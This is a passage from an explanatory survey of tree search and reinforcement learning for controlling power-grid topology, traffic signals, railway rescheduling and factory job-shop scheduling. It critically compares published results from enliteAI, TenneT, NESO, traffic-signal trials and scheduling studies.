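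The search also stops early, once it has found enough "recoveries", which are states the grid reached after running safely for a set number of steps. For example, with thresholds of ten steps and six recoveries, it would stop after finding about six ways to keep the grid running safely for 50 minutes. Stopping early makes visit counts unreliable, so the controller picks the action whose branch keeps the grid running longest.

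The last change was to replace the value network with a formula. The reward at each step is

r = exp(−u − 0.5 · n)

where n is the number of lines out of service because of overloads or the controller's own actions, and u measures how stressed the grid is. If every line is within its limit, u is the highest line load minus 0.5 (or zero if that is negative). If some lines are over their limits, u is the sum of (load − 0.5) over those lines. A grid whose busiest line is at 90 per cent has u = 0.4 and a reward of 0.67. One with two lines at 110 and 120 per cent has u = 1.3 and a reward of 0.27.

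The value formula projects the present reward forward unchanged. With a discount of 0.99 and a long horizon, it multiplies the reward by about 100, so the two grids are worth 67 and 27. Grid conditions seldom change much within a few steps, and a trained network could not predict a sudden line failure either. In enliteAI's tests, a learned value network needed more data, trained less steadily and gave worse results, though the team noted that much more computing might reverse this.

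The team trained AlphaZero only on topology actions and added a separate program to the full controller to optimise redispatch. If a topology action alone clears the congestion in simulation, the controller uses it. If not, it uses redispatch alone, provided that clears the congestion. If neither works, the controller takes the policy network's top five topology actions, finds the best redispatch for each, and chooses the pair that leaves the least congestion.

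### What the search contributed

Dorfer and colleagues tested each version on 52 simulated weeks kept out of training. They ran each week with ten random seeds, and the simulator disconnected lines at random during the runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Redispatch and curtailment (average MW) | Time per step (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | 0 | 9 |
| Policy network alone | 50.4% | 0 | 13 |
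| Brute-force simulation of all 2,000 actions | 61.1% | 0 | 153 |
| Policy network's top 25 suggestions, simulated | 65.3% | 0 | 34 |
| Redispatch alone | 74.5% | 988 | 31 |
| Tree search with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | 0 | 1,714 |
| Topology plus redispatch | 82.1% | 396 | 53 |

The 76.9 per cent score could not be achieved in practice, because the tree search in that run used the actual course of the test week, whereas a real controller has only forecasts. The team included the run to estimate the most that topology actions could do without redispatch. The score is only a rough upper bound, because the search was limited to 2,000 actions and a more thorough one with the same foreknowledge might have done better.

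Without that foreknowledge, the best topology-only result is 65.3 per cent, which is below redispatch alone. The policy network by itself did worse than brute force, which simulates all 2,000 actions and involves no learning. But simulating only the network's top 25 suggestions beat brute force by four percentage points and took less than a quarter of the time. Brute force looks only at the next step, so the network had presumably learned from the tree search which actions help later.

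The controller that reached 82.1 per cent used tree search only during training. When running, it used a network to rank actions, a simulator to check them and a conventional optimiser. By contrast, in Meppelink's *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Approach for Network Topology Control* (2023), a trained network proposes actions and a tree search checks their later consequences, starting with actions electrically close to the overloaded line.

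For a grid company, the 60 per cent drop in redispatch and curtailment is more useful than the survival rate. The survival rate is hard to translate to a real grid because the test weeks were so harsh that doing nothing lost the grid within about a fifth of the period. Even so, a controller that loses the grid in some weeks is far from ready to run one alone. All of these results come from simulation. The organisers' ranking gives some outside confirmation that the controller beat its rivals, but the figures in the table are the company's own.

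Some of the same researchers then tried the controller on tasks closer to an operator's daily work. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues used it to plan 24 hours ahead from forecasts, with the line attacks switched off. They added a setting that weights redispatch against topology actions. On days with congestion, redispatch alone removed 99.3 per cent of it and topology actions alone removed 94.8 per cent. A balanced setting removed 99.6 per cent with a fifth of the redispatch and 57 per cent of the switching. Redispatch can clear nearly all the congestion by itself on an ordinary day, so topology actions mainly save money.

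They also tested what happens when the forecast is wrong. They made topology-only plans for the expected weather, then raised or lowered all wind output by 10 per cent, or raised it on one side of the grid and lowered it on the other by 25 per cent. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion. A small share led to much worse results than doing nothing, with overloads that the researchers called potentially disastrous. These cases, which an average would hide, are the reason to test each plan against several possible forecasts before using it. The researchers expected smaller savings on real grids, partly because operators may prefer redispatch to frequent switching.

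### The Karlsruhe study

In August 2026, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published *Learning to Run Power Networks*, a test of which parts of such a controller matter. They rebuilt enliteAI's method on the 14-substation grid, where training takes little enough computation that they could train many versions. Each run lasts 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

The best version survived 98.43 per cent of the steps on average, against 91.80 per cent for the best PPO controller in the comparison. It needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for PPO.

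Most of the search's lead over PPO came from the reward. With enliteAI's reward formula, the search survived 92.83 per cent of steps, only one percentage point more than PPO. With a pass/fail reward, which is 1 for each step on which the grid is running and 0 if it has failed or the action was illegal, it survived 98.43 per cent. A richer reward that combined operating costs, overloads, distance from the default layout and spare capacity gave the worst result, 4,484 steps, or 56 per cent.

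The team's explanation is that a reward for survival matches the search, which already picks the branch that survives longest. Penalties for small overloads can turn the search away from a sequence that looks bad for a few steps and then saves the grid. This fits the last section's warning about adding terms to a reward. However, a grid company can't use the pass/fail reward as it stands, because it treats expensive and cheap plans as equally good. The PPO controller kept its own reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to search.

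Zetto and colleagues also varied how much the search relied on learning:

- With no guidance from a network, it reached 7,220 steps after 25 million training steps.
- With a learned policy network and enliteAI's value formula, it reached 7,250 steps but took much longer to train.
- With learned values as well, it was so slow that 72 hours of computing covered only 20 to 30 million training steps.

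The unguided version was therefore the most efficient to train, with almost no loss in survival. But unguided search is easier on this small grid, which has only 203 distinct actions. The search could run up to 250 simulations per decision, enough to try every action once. On enliteAI's shortlist of 2,000 actions, 250 simulations would cover only an eighth of them, so a network that guides the search toward promising actions should help more.

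The headline figure also needs some caution because it averages the best point that each of four training runs reached, which is higher than a typical point. The text describes the test scenarios as held out from training, but the caption of the results table calls them training scenarios. If the caption is right, the figure is weak evidence of performance in new conditions. PPO may also be more competitive than it looks here. Van der Sar and colleagues trained a PPO controller that survived 97.07 per cent of the steps on a 14-substation grid. The two set-ups may differ in detail, but this result would leave a gap of just over one percentage point.

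That PPO controller's survival fell from 97.07 to 4.75 per cent when van der Sar and colleagues let an opponent attack lines, which shows that a high score can mean little for security. No setting in that comparison exceeded 7.04 per cent with attacks. Zetto and colleagues describe no such attacks in their tests, so their 98.43 per cent does not establish N-1 security. It also cannot be ranked against enliteAI's 82.1 per cent, which came from a larger grid with random line failures.

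Zetto and colleagues conclude by suggesting that these controllers may work more because of search and physics-based rules than because of the learned policy. They ask whether researchers should focus on faster search and better rules as grids get larger.

The competition results give them some support. In summer 2020, second place on the 118-substation grid went to a rule-based system that simulated about 200 topology actions. The 2021 runner-up simulated 208 actions and chose the one that left the lowest maximum line load. In 2022, when enliteAI won, neither of the next two entrants used learning. The second-placed team combined a brute-force search over 314 actions with a conventional optimiser, and had tried reinforcement learning without getting better results. The third-placed team drew 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch and picked the best at each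 step. Learned controllers still took first place every year. These results suggest that a simulator and a good shortlist provide most of the performance, and that learning adds some improvement. Anyone selling a learned controller to a grid company should have to show how large that improvement is.

### GridOptions: exhaustive search in a control room

The Dutch grid company TenneT chose an approach that does not use machine learning. *C2 - GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that recommends topology actions for the next day. It covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, where new solar parks have changed the direction of power flows. Operators check the next day's grid in the evening, so the program has about an hour to run.

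It works as follows:

1. It calculates approximate load flows for every allowed layout at every time step of the next day, both with all equipment working and after each possible failure. At most three substations may be split at once.
2. It discards layouts that break a limit, and favours those that stay within limits for the longest stretch of the day.
3. It builds a graph in which each node is one layout at one time. Moving from node to node has a cost, which covers line loading and the amount of switching. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest sequence for the whole day.
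4. It repeats this with many random weightings of the costs, because operators may care more about low loading on one day and about little switching on another.
5. It groups similar plans and selects 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
6. It checks those plans with a full load-flow calculation, in the same software that operators already use, and displays them for an operator to choose from.

As an example of the third and fourth steps, suppose layout X has loading costs of 1, 5 and 5 over three hours and layout Y has costs of 3, 2 and 2. If a switch costs 1, the cheapest plan is to start in X and change to Y after the first hour, for a total of 6, compared with 7 for Y throughout. If a switch costs 3, that plan totals 8, so staying in Y is cheaper. Different weights therefore produce different plans, and the operator sees both.

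The approximate calculation, known as DC load flow, makes the grid's equations linear and leaves out voltage. Its results are typically within 1 to 2 per cent of the full calculation, but errors can reach about 25 per cent, according to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025), a review by the body that runs Britain's transmission system. On a grid the size of Britain's, the full calculation takes about 18 times as long, so GridOptions screens layouts with the approximation and runs the full calculation only on the last 20 to 30 plans. This should rule out plans that wrongly looked safe in the approximation, but the full calculation is never run on good plans that the approximation wrongly rejected.

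For a given forecast and set of weights, the shortest path is the best sequence of layouts that passed the filter. To guarantee this, the method has to examine every layout, which is practical only for a small area. If each substation had ten possible splits and at most three substations could be split at once, 9 substations would have about 88,000 layouts and 118 would have about 268 million, roughly 3,000 times as many. Somewhere between those sizes, it becomes worth training a method that learns which layouts to examine.

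TenneT's team reports that fairly simple plans with few switches often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, and that the plans were clearly better than the ones operators usually considered. TenneT is reporting on its own tool, and the team left a detailed analysis of many congested days for a separate article. The 10 to 20 per cent reduction is in line loading, so it can't be compared with enliteAI's 60 per cent, which measures redispatch and curtailment.

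TenneT first deployed a simpler version of the design, giving operators a fixed shortlist of plans that the program checks against each day's forecast. Producing new plans every day took too long, mainly because of the first and last steps in the list. It also overloaded the operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it on a live grid. The search for new plans runs separately on past days, and the team goes through any additions with the operators, perhaps once a month. Faster software would fix the delay but not the overload, and a learned controller that invents a new plan every five minutes would make the overload worse.

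The tool was still in use in late 2025. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a Delft thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, counts it among the first AI-based decision tools that grid companies have deployed. It still only gives advice, and information flows only from the tool to the operator. TenneT has since worked on calculation speed. Its new ReFlow platform, first released for production in March 2026, spreads grid security calculations over many parallel workers and adds more as the queue grows, according to the open-source foundation LF Energy (2026). Such a platform could shorten the final check in GridOptions, but LF Energy reports no such use.

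### How far such tools have got

Other grid companies are working on the same problem. The Elia Group runs the Belgian grid and, through its subsidiary 50Hertz, part of the German grid. It is developing a topology optimiser called ToOp. 50Hertz has also worked with TenneT's German company on a fast solver for approximate load flows, the kind of calculation that takes up much of GridOptions' hour of computing.

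The NESO review, the broadest survey of these efforts, included interviews with six vendors and nine grid companies. NESO found partly developed tools in operation at 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, but only in test environments or as limited support for the control room. None handles overloads, voltage and stability together, automatically and accurately, on a full-sized grid. Most deal with overloads, because the approximate load flow covers those, but not with excessive voltage, which drove the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

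Only a handful of grid companies have begun to use machine learning for this task, and NESO calls their work early but promising. It says learned methods give very fast answers and can find new strategies, but they perform poorly when the network changes, are less accurate on unfamiliar data and make decisions that are hard to explain. Network changes are a practical problem because lines on a real grid go out for maintenance and new ones come into service. GridOptions avoids this problem by recalculating everything from the current grid model. Other grid tasks have been fully automated, such as at the Swiss grid company Swissgrid, where a program activates balancing power by itself, but NESO describes the choice of topology actions in Britain as wholly manual.

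There is little evidence on savings. NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025) cites savings of $100 million at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, with a tool from the vendor NewGrid. The figure comes from a conference presentation, so it counts as self-reported by NewGrid or MISO. In NESO's own trial of NewGrid's service in 2020–21, one recommendation saved £425,000. University researchers have reported cutting congestion costs by up to 50 per cent, but their methods calculate too slowly and require too much switching for a control room.

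NESO estimates that optimising just two or three topology actions at a time would save 1 to 3 per cent of the cost of balancing the British system, which it equates to £75 million a year. Balancing cost £2,506 million in 2023–24, so the range is about £25 million to £75 million. NESO puts the cost of full automation at £50–100 million over several years. Subject to funding, it wants a first version by March 2028 that would use the approximate load flow to relieve overloads across the whole British grid. Full load flows, voltage and stability would follow over about ten years.

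## Road signals and railway rescheduling

A controller at a road junction has far fewer actions to choose from than one on a power grid. A standard North American four-way junction allows only eight combinations of green lights, so there is no need to spend 72 hours computing a shortlist. Control is still difficult because car arrivals are uncertain and each junction affects its neighbours. Cities' existing methods are also hard to beat.

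### How a signal works

A phase gives a green light to one stream of traffic, or to several that don't conflict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) models the usual North American arrangement. It has eight phases, one for each left turn and each through movement, divided into two groups called rings. One phase from each ring can run at a time, and both main-road phases must end before any cross-street phase begins. That leaves eight allowed pairs, such as both main-road left turns together, or a left turn with the through traffic from the same direction.

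Each green also has a minimum length, partly so that pedestrians can finish crossing. Someone who walks at 1.2 metres per second needs 12.5 seconds to cross a 15-metre road. Each green is followed by a clearance time, in which a yellow light and then a red light in all directions let the junction empty. The controller has a real choice only after the minimum green. Kwesiga and colleagues' program works out which pairs are legal at that moment and prevents the policy network from choosing any others.

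Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, describe four kinds of choice that designers have given to learning controllers:

- pick any phase next, in any order;
- keep the current phase or switch to the next, deciding again every few seconds;
- set the length of the next green outright;
- keep the phases in a fixed order and adjust each green by a few seconds from one cycle to the next.

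Kwesiga and colleagues chose the first, limited to the legal pairs. Huang and colleagues chose the last, because drivers expect a fixed order and frequent switching makes signals unpredictable. Their controller can leave a green unchanged or change its length by 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds.

### The methods to beat

A fixed plan gives each phase a set green time. Engineers base the plan on past traffic counts and usually make different plans for different times of day. The green times do not adjust to the cars present.

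Vehicle-actuated control uses sensors to extend or end a green light. With a gap setting of three seconds, for example, once the light has been green for its minimum time, it ends when three seconds pass without a car or when it reaches its maximum time. Kwesiga and colleagues call vehicle-actuated control the current state of practice.

Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS adjust the length of the whole cycle, each phase's share of it, and the offset (the delay between greens at neighbouring junctions). Oakland County, Michigan, began using adaptive signals in the early 1990s, and about 850 of its 1,500 signals are now adaptive, according to the University of Michigan's *Faster commutes in Oakland County*.

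The max-pressure rule needs no training and no forecast. It gives the next green to the phase with the highest pressure:

pressure = Σ s · (q_in − q_out)

The sum covers every movement in the phase. q_in is the number of cars waiting to make the movement, q_out is the number queuing on the road they would enter, and s is the rate at which cars can drive off. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north, with 9 queuing on the road beyond, and 8 are waiting to go east, with 1 queuing on the road beyond. If s is the same for both, the pressures are 12 − 9 = 3 and 8 − 1 = 7. The eastbound cars get the green light even though their queue is shorter, because letting the northbound cars go would mostly move their queue to the next junction.

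Pravin Varaiya published the rule for signal networks in 2013 and proved that it keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any other method could. The proof assumes that roads never fill up, which is least realistic in heavy traffic, when a city most needs the guarantee. Even so, the rule is simple, so comparing a learned controller with it is a good test of whether learning is worth the effort.

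### Results in simulation

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning controller for 12 junctions on the city's Sheppard Avenue. The controller took account of congestion at each junction and further upstream, with less weight for more distant queues. Vehicles spent about 1,878 hours in the network, compared with 2,303 hours under the city's own signal plan, a reduction of 18.5 per cent (the Department reports about 19). Retiming the existing plan might have achieved part of this reduction, so the comparison doesn't show how much is due to learning.

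Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, tested their controllers in a simulation calibrated to traffic in Coral Gables, Florida. The controllers cut delay along a corridor by 4.9 to 19.9 per cent compared with actuated control.

These gains may not last if traffic changes after training, a problem Kwesiga and colleagues studied. They trained one PPO controller on a single demand pattern (how many cars travel from each approach to each exit) and another on three patterns. Both controlled the same hypothetical junction in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The team compared them with an actuated signal whose timings were optimised separately for each test pattern. On a pattern that both controllers had seen in training, they cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent relative to the actuated signal,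 depending on the movement.

On the least familiar pattern, the controller trained on one pattern did worse than the actuated signal for eastbound traffic, both straight ahead and turning left. The controller trained on three patterns still did better than the actuated signal on most movements. It did slightly worse on two left turns with only 60 cars an hour each, for the same reason that the side street had long waits in the earlier example.

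Varied training helped, but the test pattern was less familiar to the first controller than to the second. The team scored the difference between patterns from 0 (identical) to 1. The test pattern differed by 0.603 from the first controller's only training pattern, but by 0.349 from the nearest of the second controller's three. The study therefore doesn't show how the second controller would perform in traffic that differed as much from its own training patterns as the test pattern did from the first controller's.

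The team also kept demand between 50 and 105 per cent of the junction's capacity, because control methods differ little outside that range. In light traffic, minimum green times largely determine the signal timing, and in severe congestion most phases run to their maximum length. A city should therefore not apply the 11 to 32 per cent figure to the whole day. The simulated junction had no right turns, and its drivers followed SUMO's default settings.

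Huang and colleagues tested a similar idea on a model of five closely spaced junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan, using the commercial simulator Vissim. They argue that a controller trained on constant traffic can do well by memorising a timetable, without reacting to the cars. To prevent this, they varied the shares of cars going straight, left and right. If 60 per cent normally go straight, 30 per cent turn left and 10 per cent turn right, one training run might raise the straight share by a fifth and lower the left-turn share by the same proportion. That gives 72, 24 and 10, which the program rescales to about 68, 23 and 9 per cent so that they add up to 100.

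All the learned controllers trained only on peak-hour traffic of about 4,800 vehicles an hour. They were then tested both at the peak and in late-evening traffic of about 1,800 vehicles an hour.

| Method | Average travel time, peak (seconds) | Average travel time, off-peak (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 383.9 | 129.2 |
| Max-pressure | 265.8 | 126.6 |
| Learned, constant turning shares | 249.5 | 130.3 |
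| Learned, varied turning shares | 230.6 | 124.4 |

Off-peak, the controller trained on constant turning shares was slower than even the fixed plan. Varied training fixed this, but the controller's lead over max-pressure was less than 2 per cent off-peak, compared with 13 per cent at the peak. Varied training also made the average waiting time at the peak 7 per cent longer than with constant shares, which the table doesn't show, although total travel time was shorter.

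Moving a controller to a different road network is a harder test. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran several controllers on public data from Jinan, China. In one test, Advanced-CoLight, an established reinforcement learning method, gave an average travel time of 247 seconds when trained on the test network but 347 seconds when trained elsewhere. Max-pressure, which needs no training, achieved 274 seconds. The team's own controller, also called Traffic-R1, is a small language model trained with reinforcement learning to choose signal phases. Without training on the test network, it achieved 270 seconds, 77 seconds less than Advanced-CoLight trained elsewhere but only 4 seconds less than max-pressure.

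### Results on real roads

San Anselmo, a town near San Francisco, installed an AI-based controller in August 2025 at the Hub, the busiest junction in Marin County. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) explains that cameras track vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The controller simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and selects the best timing from a set of allowed signal plans. According to the vendor, in Y Combinator's *Roundabout Technologies*, it simulates every possible signal state and picks the one with the lowest waiting times. As described, the method is search with a simulator, similar to AlphaZero without the learned networks.

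The Department reports that the system cut time spent in traffic at the junction by about 30 per cent. The figure appears to come from the vendor, Roundabout Technologies, and its publication by a government department does not mean it was independently checked. Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* cites the company's initial analysis for a cut of over 30 per cent in peak-hour waiting. It also quotes a town official, Scott Schneider, who called the data imperfect and said the town was redoing its traffic study to make the comparison "apples to apples". In KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*, the town's public works director, Sean Condry, gave a lower figure of about 25 per cent for the afternoon peak.

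The reports describe a before-and-after comparison at one junction, with no control group. If traffic became lighter for some other reason, the resulting drop in delay would look like an effect of the controller. Measuring delay at similar, unchanged junctions over the same period would help separate the two. If average delay fell from 40 to 30 seconds at the Hub and from 40 to 36 at those junctions, the controller could account for six of the ten seconds saved.

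The saving is also small per vehicle. Condry puts it at about 90 hours a day across 65,000 vehicles, or five seconds each. Some of it may come from better sensing, since the new cameras can see up the road, while typical ones only detect a car at the light. The cameras accounted for $25,000 of the $30,000 installation cost. The system could still be a good purchase at that price, but the figures provide little evidence of the value of its search.

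Zou and colleagues report a somewhat better designed trial of Traffic-R1 at ten junctions in a large, unnamed Chinese city. For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control by its staff. On weekdays between 16:00 and 19:30, the average queue was 9.3 per cent shorter with Traffic-R1 and the longest queue was 4.4 per cent shorter. Daily staff time fell from over two hours to a little over half an hour.

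Alternating weeks protects against a steady trend in traffic, but it leaves only about three weeks under each condition, so one week of bad weather could account for much of the difference. Zou and colleagues, who are reporting on their own system, describe no junctions left unchanged for comparison, which could have revealed such an effect. For routine traffic, a separate program forecast the next day's flows, Traffic-R1 proposed a timing plan, and the city's experts approved it. Traffic-R1 made immediate adjustments only during incidents, under supervision. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for a planning assistant than for a controller that chooses each phase by itself.

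Boston has tested software advice at more junctions. Google's Green Light service analyses movement data from phones and recommends small timing changes, which the city's engineers review. The city evaluated the changes with the traffic analytics company INRIX, which is better than relying on the vendor's figures, and reports an average 13.5 per cent reduction in delay in the second phase of its pilot. But the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* reports that engineers reversed the changes at about a third of locations. A controller acting without review would have needed its own way to detect those failures.

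### Why cities keep control of their signals

The best signal timing for one junction can be bad for the next. At 50 kilometres per hour, cars take about 22 seconds to cover the 300 metres between two junctions, so engineers can set the second light to turn green 22 seconds after the first. If a controller at the second junction ends its green early to serve a side street, it stops the whole group of cars arriving from the first. Huang and colleagues address this by giving the value network data from all five junctions during training. In operation, each controller uses data only from its own junction and the adjacent ones. When they trained each controller with a separate value network instead, average travel time at the peak rose from 231 to 298 seconds, which is worse than max-pressure.

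Kwesiga and colleagues also assume that the number of vehicles in every lane is known, but the fixed-point sensors at many junctions can't supply it. A sensor 40 metres before the stop line can detect that the queue has reached it, but can't distinguish a queue of 7 cars from one of 30. Max-pressure has the same problem. Kwesiga and colleagues leave imperfect data and sensor failures to future work. A later section covers the further risk of deliberately manipulated data.

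The reward can also leave out some road users. Kwesiga and colleagues count only vehicle delay, and Huang and colleagues model only four-wheeled vehicles. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that traffic engineers in Manchester, another city that tried Green Light, often ignored the recommendations. They had timed many signals to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential streets, so reducing stops for cars was not their main aim. The Chinese city in the Traffic-R1 trial requires a pedestrian phase at peak hours, regardless of the model's output.

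Rapid phase changes surprise drivers and also waste capacity. If clearance takes five seconds, as in Zou and colleagues' simulations, changing after every 15-second green loses a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth for 45-second greens. A controller that reacts to every small change in the queues can therefore make them longer.

For these reasons, cities tend to let a program choose among approved plans or make small adjustments. Separate hardware in the signal cabinet also blocks conflicting green lights, regardless of the program's output.

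### Rescheduling trains after a delay

On a railway, a late train delays others that need the same track. The dispatcher has to decide which train goes first, where the others wait and whether to reroute or cancel any of them.

Suppose a late freight train reaches a single-track section at 10:06 and needs 20 minutes to clear it. An express is due there at 10:10 and needs 8 minutes. If the freight train goes first, the express waits 16 minutes. If the dispatcher holds the freight train, it waits 12 minutes and the express runs on time. Holding the freight train causes less delay, unless it then misses its slot at the next junction and delays three more trains. Thirty such either-or decisions have more than a billion combinations. Some end in deadlock, where two trains face each other on the same track and neither can move forward.

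The Swiss railway company SBB and the competition platform AIcrowd developed Flatland, a simulated railway, to test programs on this problem. Its track lies on a grid of square cells, each with room for one train. At every step, the program directs each train to continue, turn at a switch or stop. Trains break down at random and temporarily block the track, so a plan that was safe at the start can fail later.

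In the 2020 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, entrants had to bring as many trains as possible to their destinations as quickly as possible. The organisers reported that the best entries used planning methods from operations research. Reinforcement learning entries ranked below them, though the organisers considered several promising.

The winning program first planned routes one train at a time, with each new route avoiding those already planned. It then repeatedly replanned the routes of small groups of trains and kept the changes that helped. After a breakdown, it could have the remaining trains pass through each cell in the order originally planned. A train might then have to wait, but the delay could not create a deadlock. The program also replanned some routes when a breakdown made them too slow.

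Planning probably did well for the same reason that constraint programming suits a job shop with many strict rules. In railway rescheduling, the trains are the jobs and the track sections are the machines, and a planner can rule out deadlocks directly.

Planning methods won again by a wide margin in 2021. Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM*, report that the best reinforcement learning entry that year scored only 27.9. Their learned controller, built after the competition, scored 125.3, which they describe as comparable to the second- and third-best planning methods. Researchers continue to use Flatland, including in the European AI4REALNET project. The competition results are several years old, so they don't rule out a learned controller that beats the planners today. But a railway would need to test such a controller on its own track layout and delays,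 because Flatland leaves out much of what dispatchers have to consider, such as missed connections and train crews' working hours.

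## Factories, process plants and cooling systems

Scheduling a factory is much like rescheduling trains, and it closely resembles a board game when processing times are reliable. Controlling a chemical process or a cooling system is different because the settings are continuous, the process has no natural end, and opening a valve now may change the product half an hour later. Researchers have therefore tried tree search on factory schedules, while the learned controllers that companies report running in process plants use other methods.

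### The job-shop problem

In a job shop, each job visits its machines in a set order. Each step is called an operation, and a machine finishes one operation before starting another. The usual aim is to minimize the makespan, the total time needed to finish all the jobs.

Suppose a workshop has a saw, a drill and three jobs:

| Job | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saw, 4 hours | Drill, 1 hour |
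| B | Saw, 1 hour | Drill, 4 hours |
| C | Drill, 2 hours | Saw, 2 hours |

Job C can go straight to the drill, so the first decision is whether to saw A or B first. If the saw takes B, then A, then C, neither machine is idle and all three jobs are finished after 7 hours. No schedule can be shorter, because each machine has 7 hours of work. If the saw takes A, then C, then B, job B doesn't reach the drill until hour 7, and the makespan is 11 hours.

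Both orders come from priority rules, which many factories use because they give an answer immediately. "Shortest processing time first" picks the waiting operation that takes the least time and produces the 7-hour schedule here, while "longest processing time first" produces the 11-hour one. With other jobs, the longest-first rule can produce the shorter schedule.

Trying every possible schedule quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. If six jobs each visit six machines, they can queue in 720 orders at each machine. That makes about 10¹⁷ combinations, although in many of them the orders contradict each other. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, the number is above 10¹⁸¹.

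### Tree search on small and medium problems

Kemmerling, Abdelrazeq and Schmitt (2024), in *Solving Job Shop Problems with Neural Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested which parts of AlphaZero are useful for job shops. At each move, their program picks a job and places its next operation at the earliest possible time, possibly between operations already on the schedule. The reward comes at the end and depends on the gap to the optimum, the percentage by which the makespan exceeds the shortest possible one. The table gives the average gap on problems not used in training.

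| Method | 6 jobs, 6 machines | 15 jobs, 15 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with neural networks | 4.1% | 17.9% |
| Shortest processing time first | 16.1% | 26.9% |
| PPO | 16.7% | 33.5% |
| Longest processing time first | 21.7% | 37.7% |

Most of the improvement on the small problems came from the search. In a first experiment, completing each schedule with random moves worked slightly better than completing it with the policy network. Relying on a value network's estimate instead, as AlphaZero does, worked much worse than either. The value network was still useful for giving each new branch a starting estimate, which let the program complete schedules from far fewer places in the tree and find ones that were just as good.

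On the larger problems, the policy network did better than random moves on average, especially when the program had time for at most ten simulations per move. This fits the suggestion in the section on power grids that learning helps more when the search can cover only a small part of the options.

Kemmerling and colleagues also found that the amount of search mattered a lot at decision time but little during training. Raising the number of simulations per move at decision time from 10 to 100 cut the gap by about four percentage points, but raising it from 100 to 200 cut it by less than one. A factory could therefore train the program with little search, then let it search for as long as the planner can wait for a decision. PPO doesn't search, so it has no such setting.

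The comparison favours tree search. The team trained 2,160 versions of their program in one experiment alone, and the 4.1 per cent figure is the best version's result on the test problems, while PPO ran mostly on default settings. The comparison also included no constraint-programming solver. Calculating the reward requires knowing the shortest possible makespan for every problem, so another method must already have found it.

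*Sheet-Metal Production Scheduling Using AlphaGo Zero*, by Rinciog, Mieth and colleagues (2020), addresses a more complicated kind of factory, where a machine cuts several parts from one metal sheet and workers then bend them and assemble them into products. The cutting time depends on which parts share the sheet, and a poor grouping wastes metal. The reward is the value of the finished products minus the cost of the metal and a penalty for lateness.

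The team first trained the network to imitate a rule that gives priority to the job with the earliest due date. They then let the program improve by playing through schedules for about five days on 12 processor cores and two graphics processors. They tested it on 80 simulated problems with up to 70 jobs and six workstations. After imitation alone, the program still did worse than the due-date rule. After further training, it had the best average score and found the best schedule most often.

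Kemmerling and colleagues describe the improvement over the rule as marginal. The other method compared, a plain tree search, came last, but it had only six simulations per decision, very few for a problem of this size. Rinciog and colleagues also simplified the factory. They assumed that parts would fit on a sheet if their total area was less than the sheet's, whatever their shapes, and they left out set-up times and absent workers. They acknowledged that real plants would need schedules for hundreds of jobs.

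### Problems the size of a real factory

In *Investigating the Monte-Carlo Tree Search approach for the job shop scheduling problem*, Boveroux, Ernst and Louveaux (2025) generated 20 artificial problems with statistics similar to those of a plant's records, which covered 51 machines, 828 jobs and 6,057 operations. Each problem has 600 to 1,000 jobs and 50 to 70 machines. Their tree search uses no neural networks. It minimises the weighted sum of completion times, which favours finishing important jobs early, so the results can't be compared with makespans.

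A search that schedules one operation per move needs 4,000 to 6,000 moves to complete one of these schedules. With the small number of simulations the team allowed, it did no better than a simple rule. The team's better versions schedule a whole job at each move and choose between priority rules, which leaves only a few options per move. They can also push an operation into a gap that is too short for it. If the program accepts gaps of at least 60 per cent of the required time, a five-hour operation can go into a three-hour gap, and the work after it is delayed by two hours.

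| Method | Average weighted completion time (hundred millions) |
|---|---|
| Tree search, whole jobs, short gaps allowed | 1.54 |
| Rule: job with the least total work first | 1.65 |
| Tree search, one operation at a time | 1.68 |
| Constraint programming | 1.71 |

The best tree search beat constraint programming by 10 per cent and the rule by 6 per cent. The rule produces a schedule almost immediately, while the versions of the search that allow short gaps took between 1 and 3.5 hours. Those run times are acceptable for planning overnight but not for repairing a schedule while machines stand idle.

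The constraint-programming result is suspiciously poor, because the solver did worse than a rule that needs almost no computing. Boveroux and colleagues don't give a time limit for the solver, and they guided it with "shortest processing time first", although "least work first" was clearly better for this objective. A solver that starts from the better rule's schedule would normally return one at least as good. The study is reasonable evidence that tree search can improve on simple rules at this scale, but its evidence that tree search beats constraint programming is weak.

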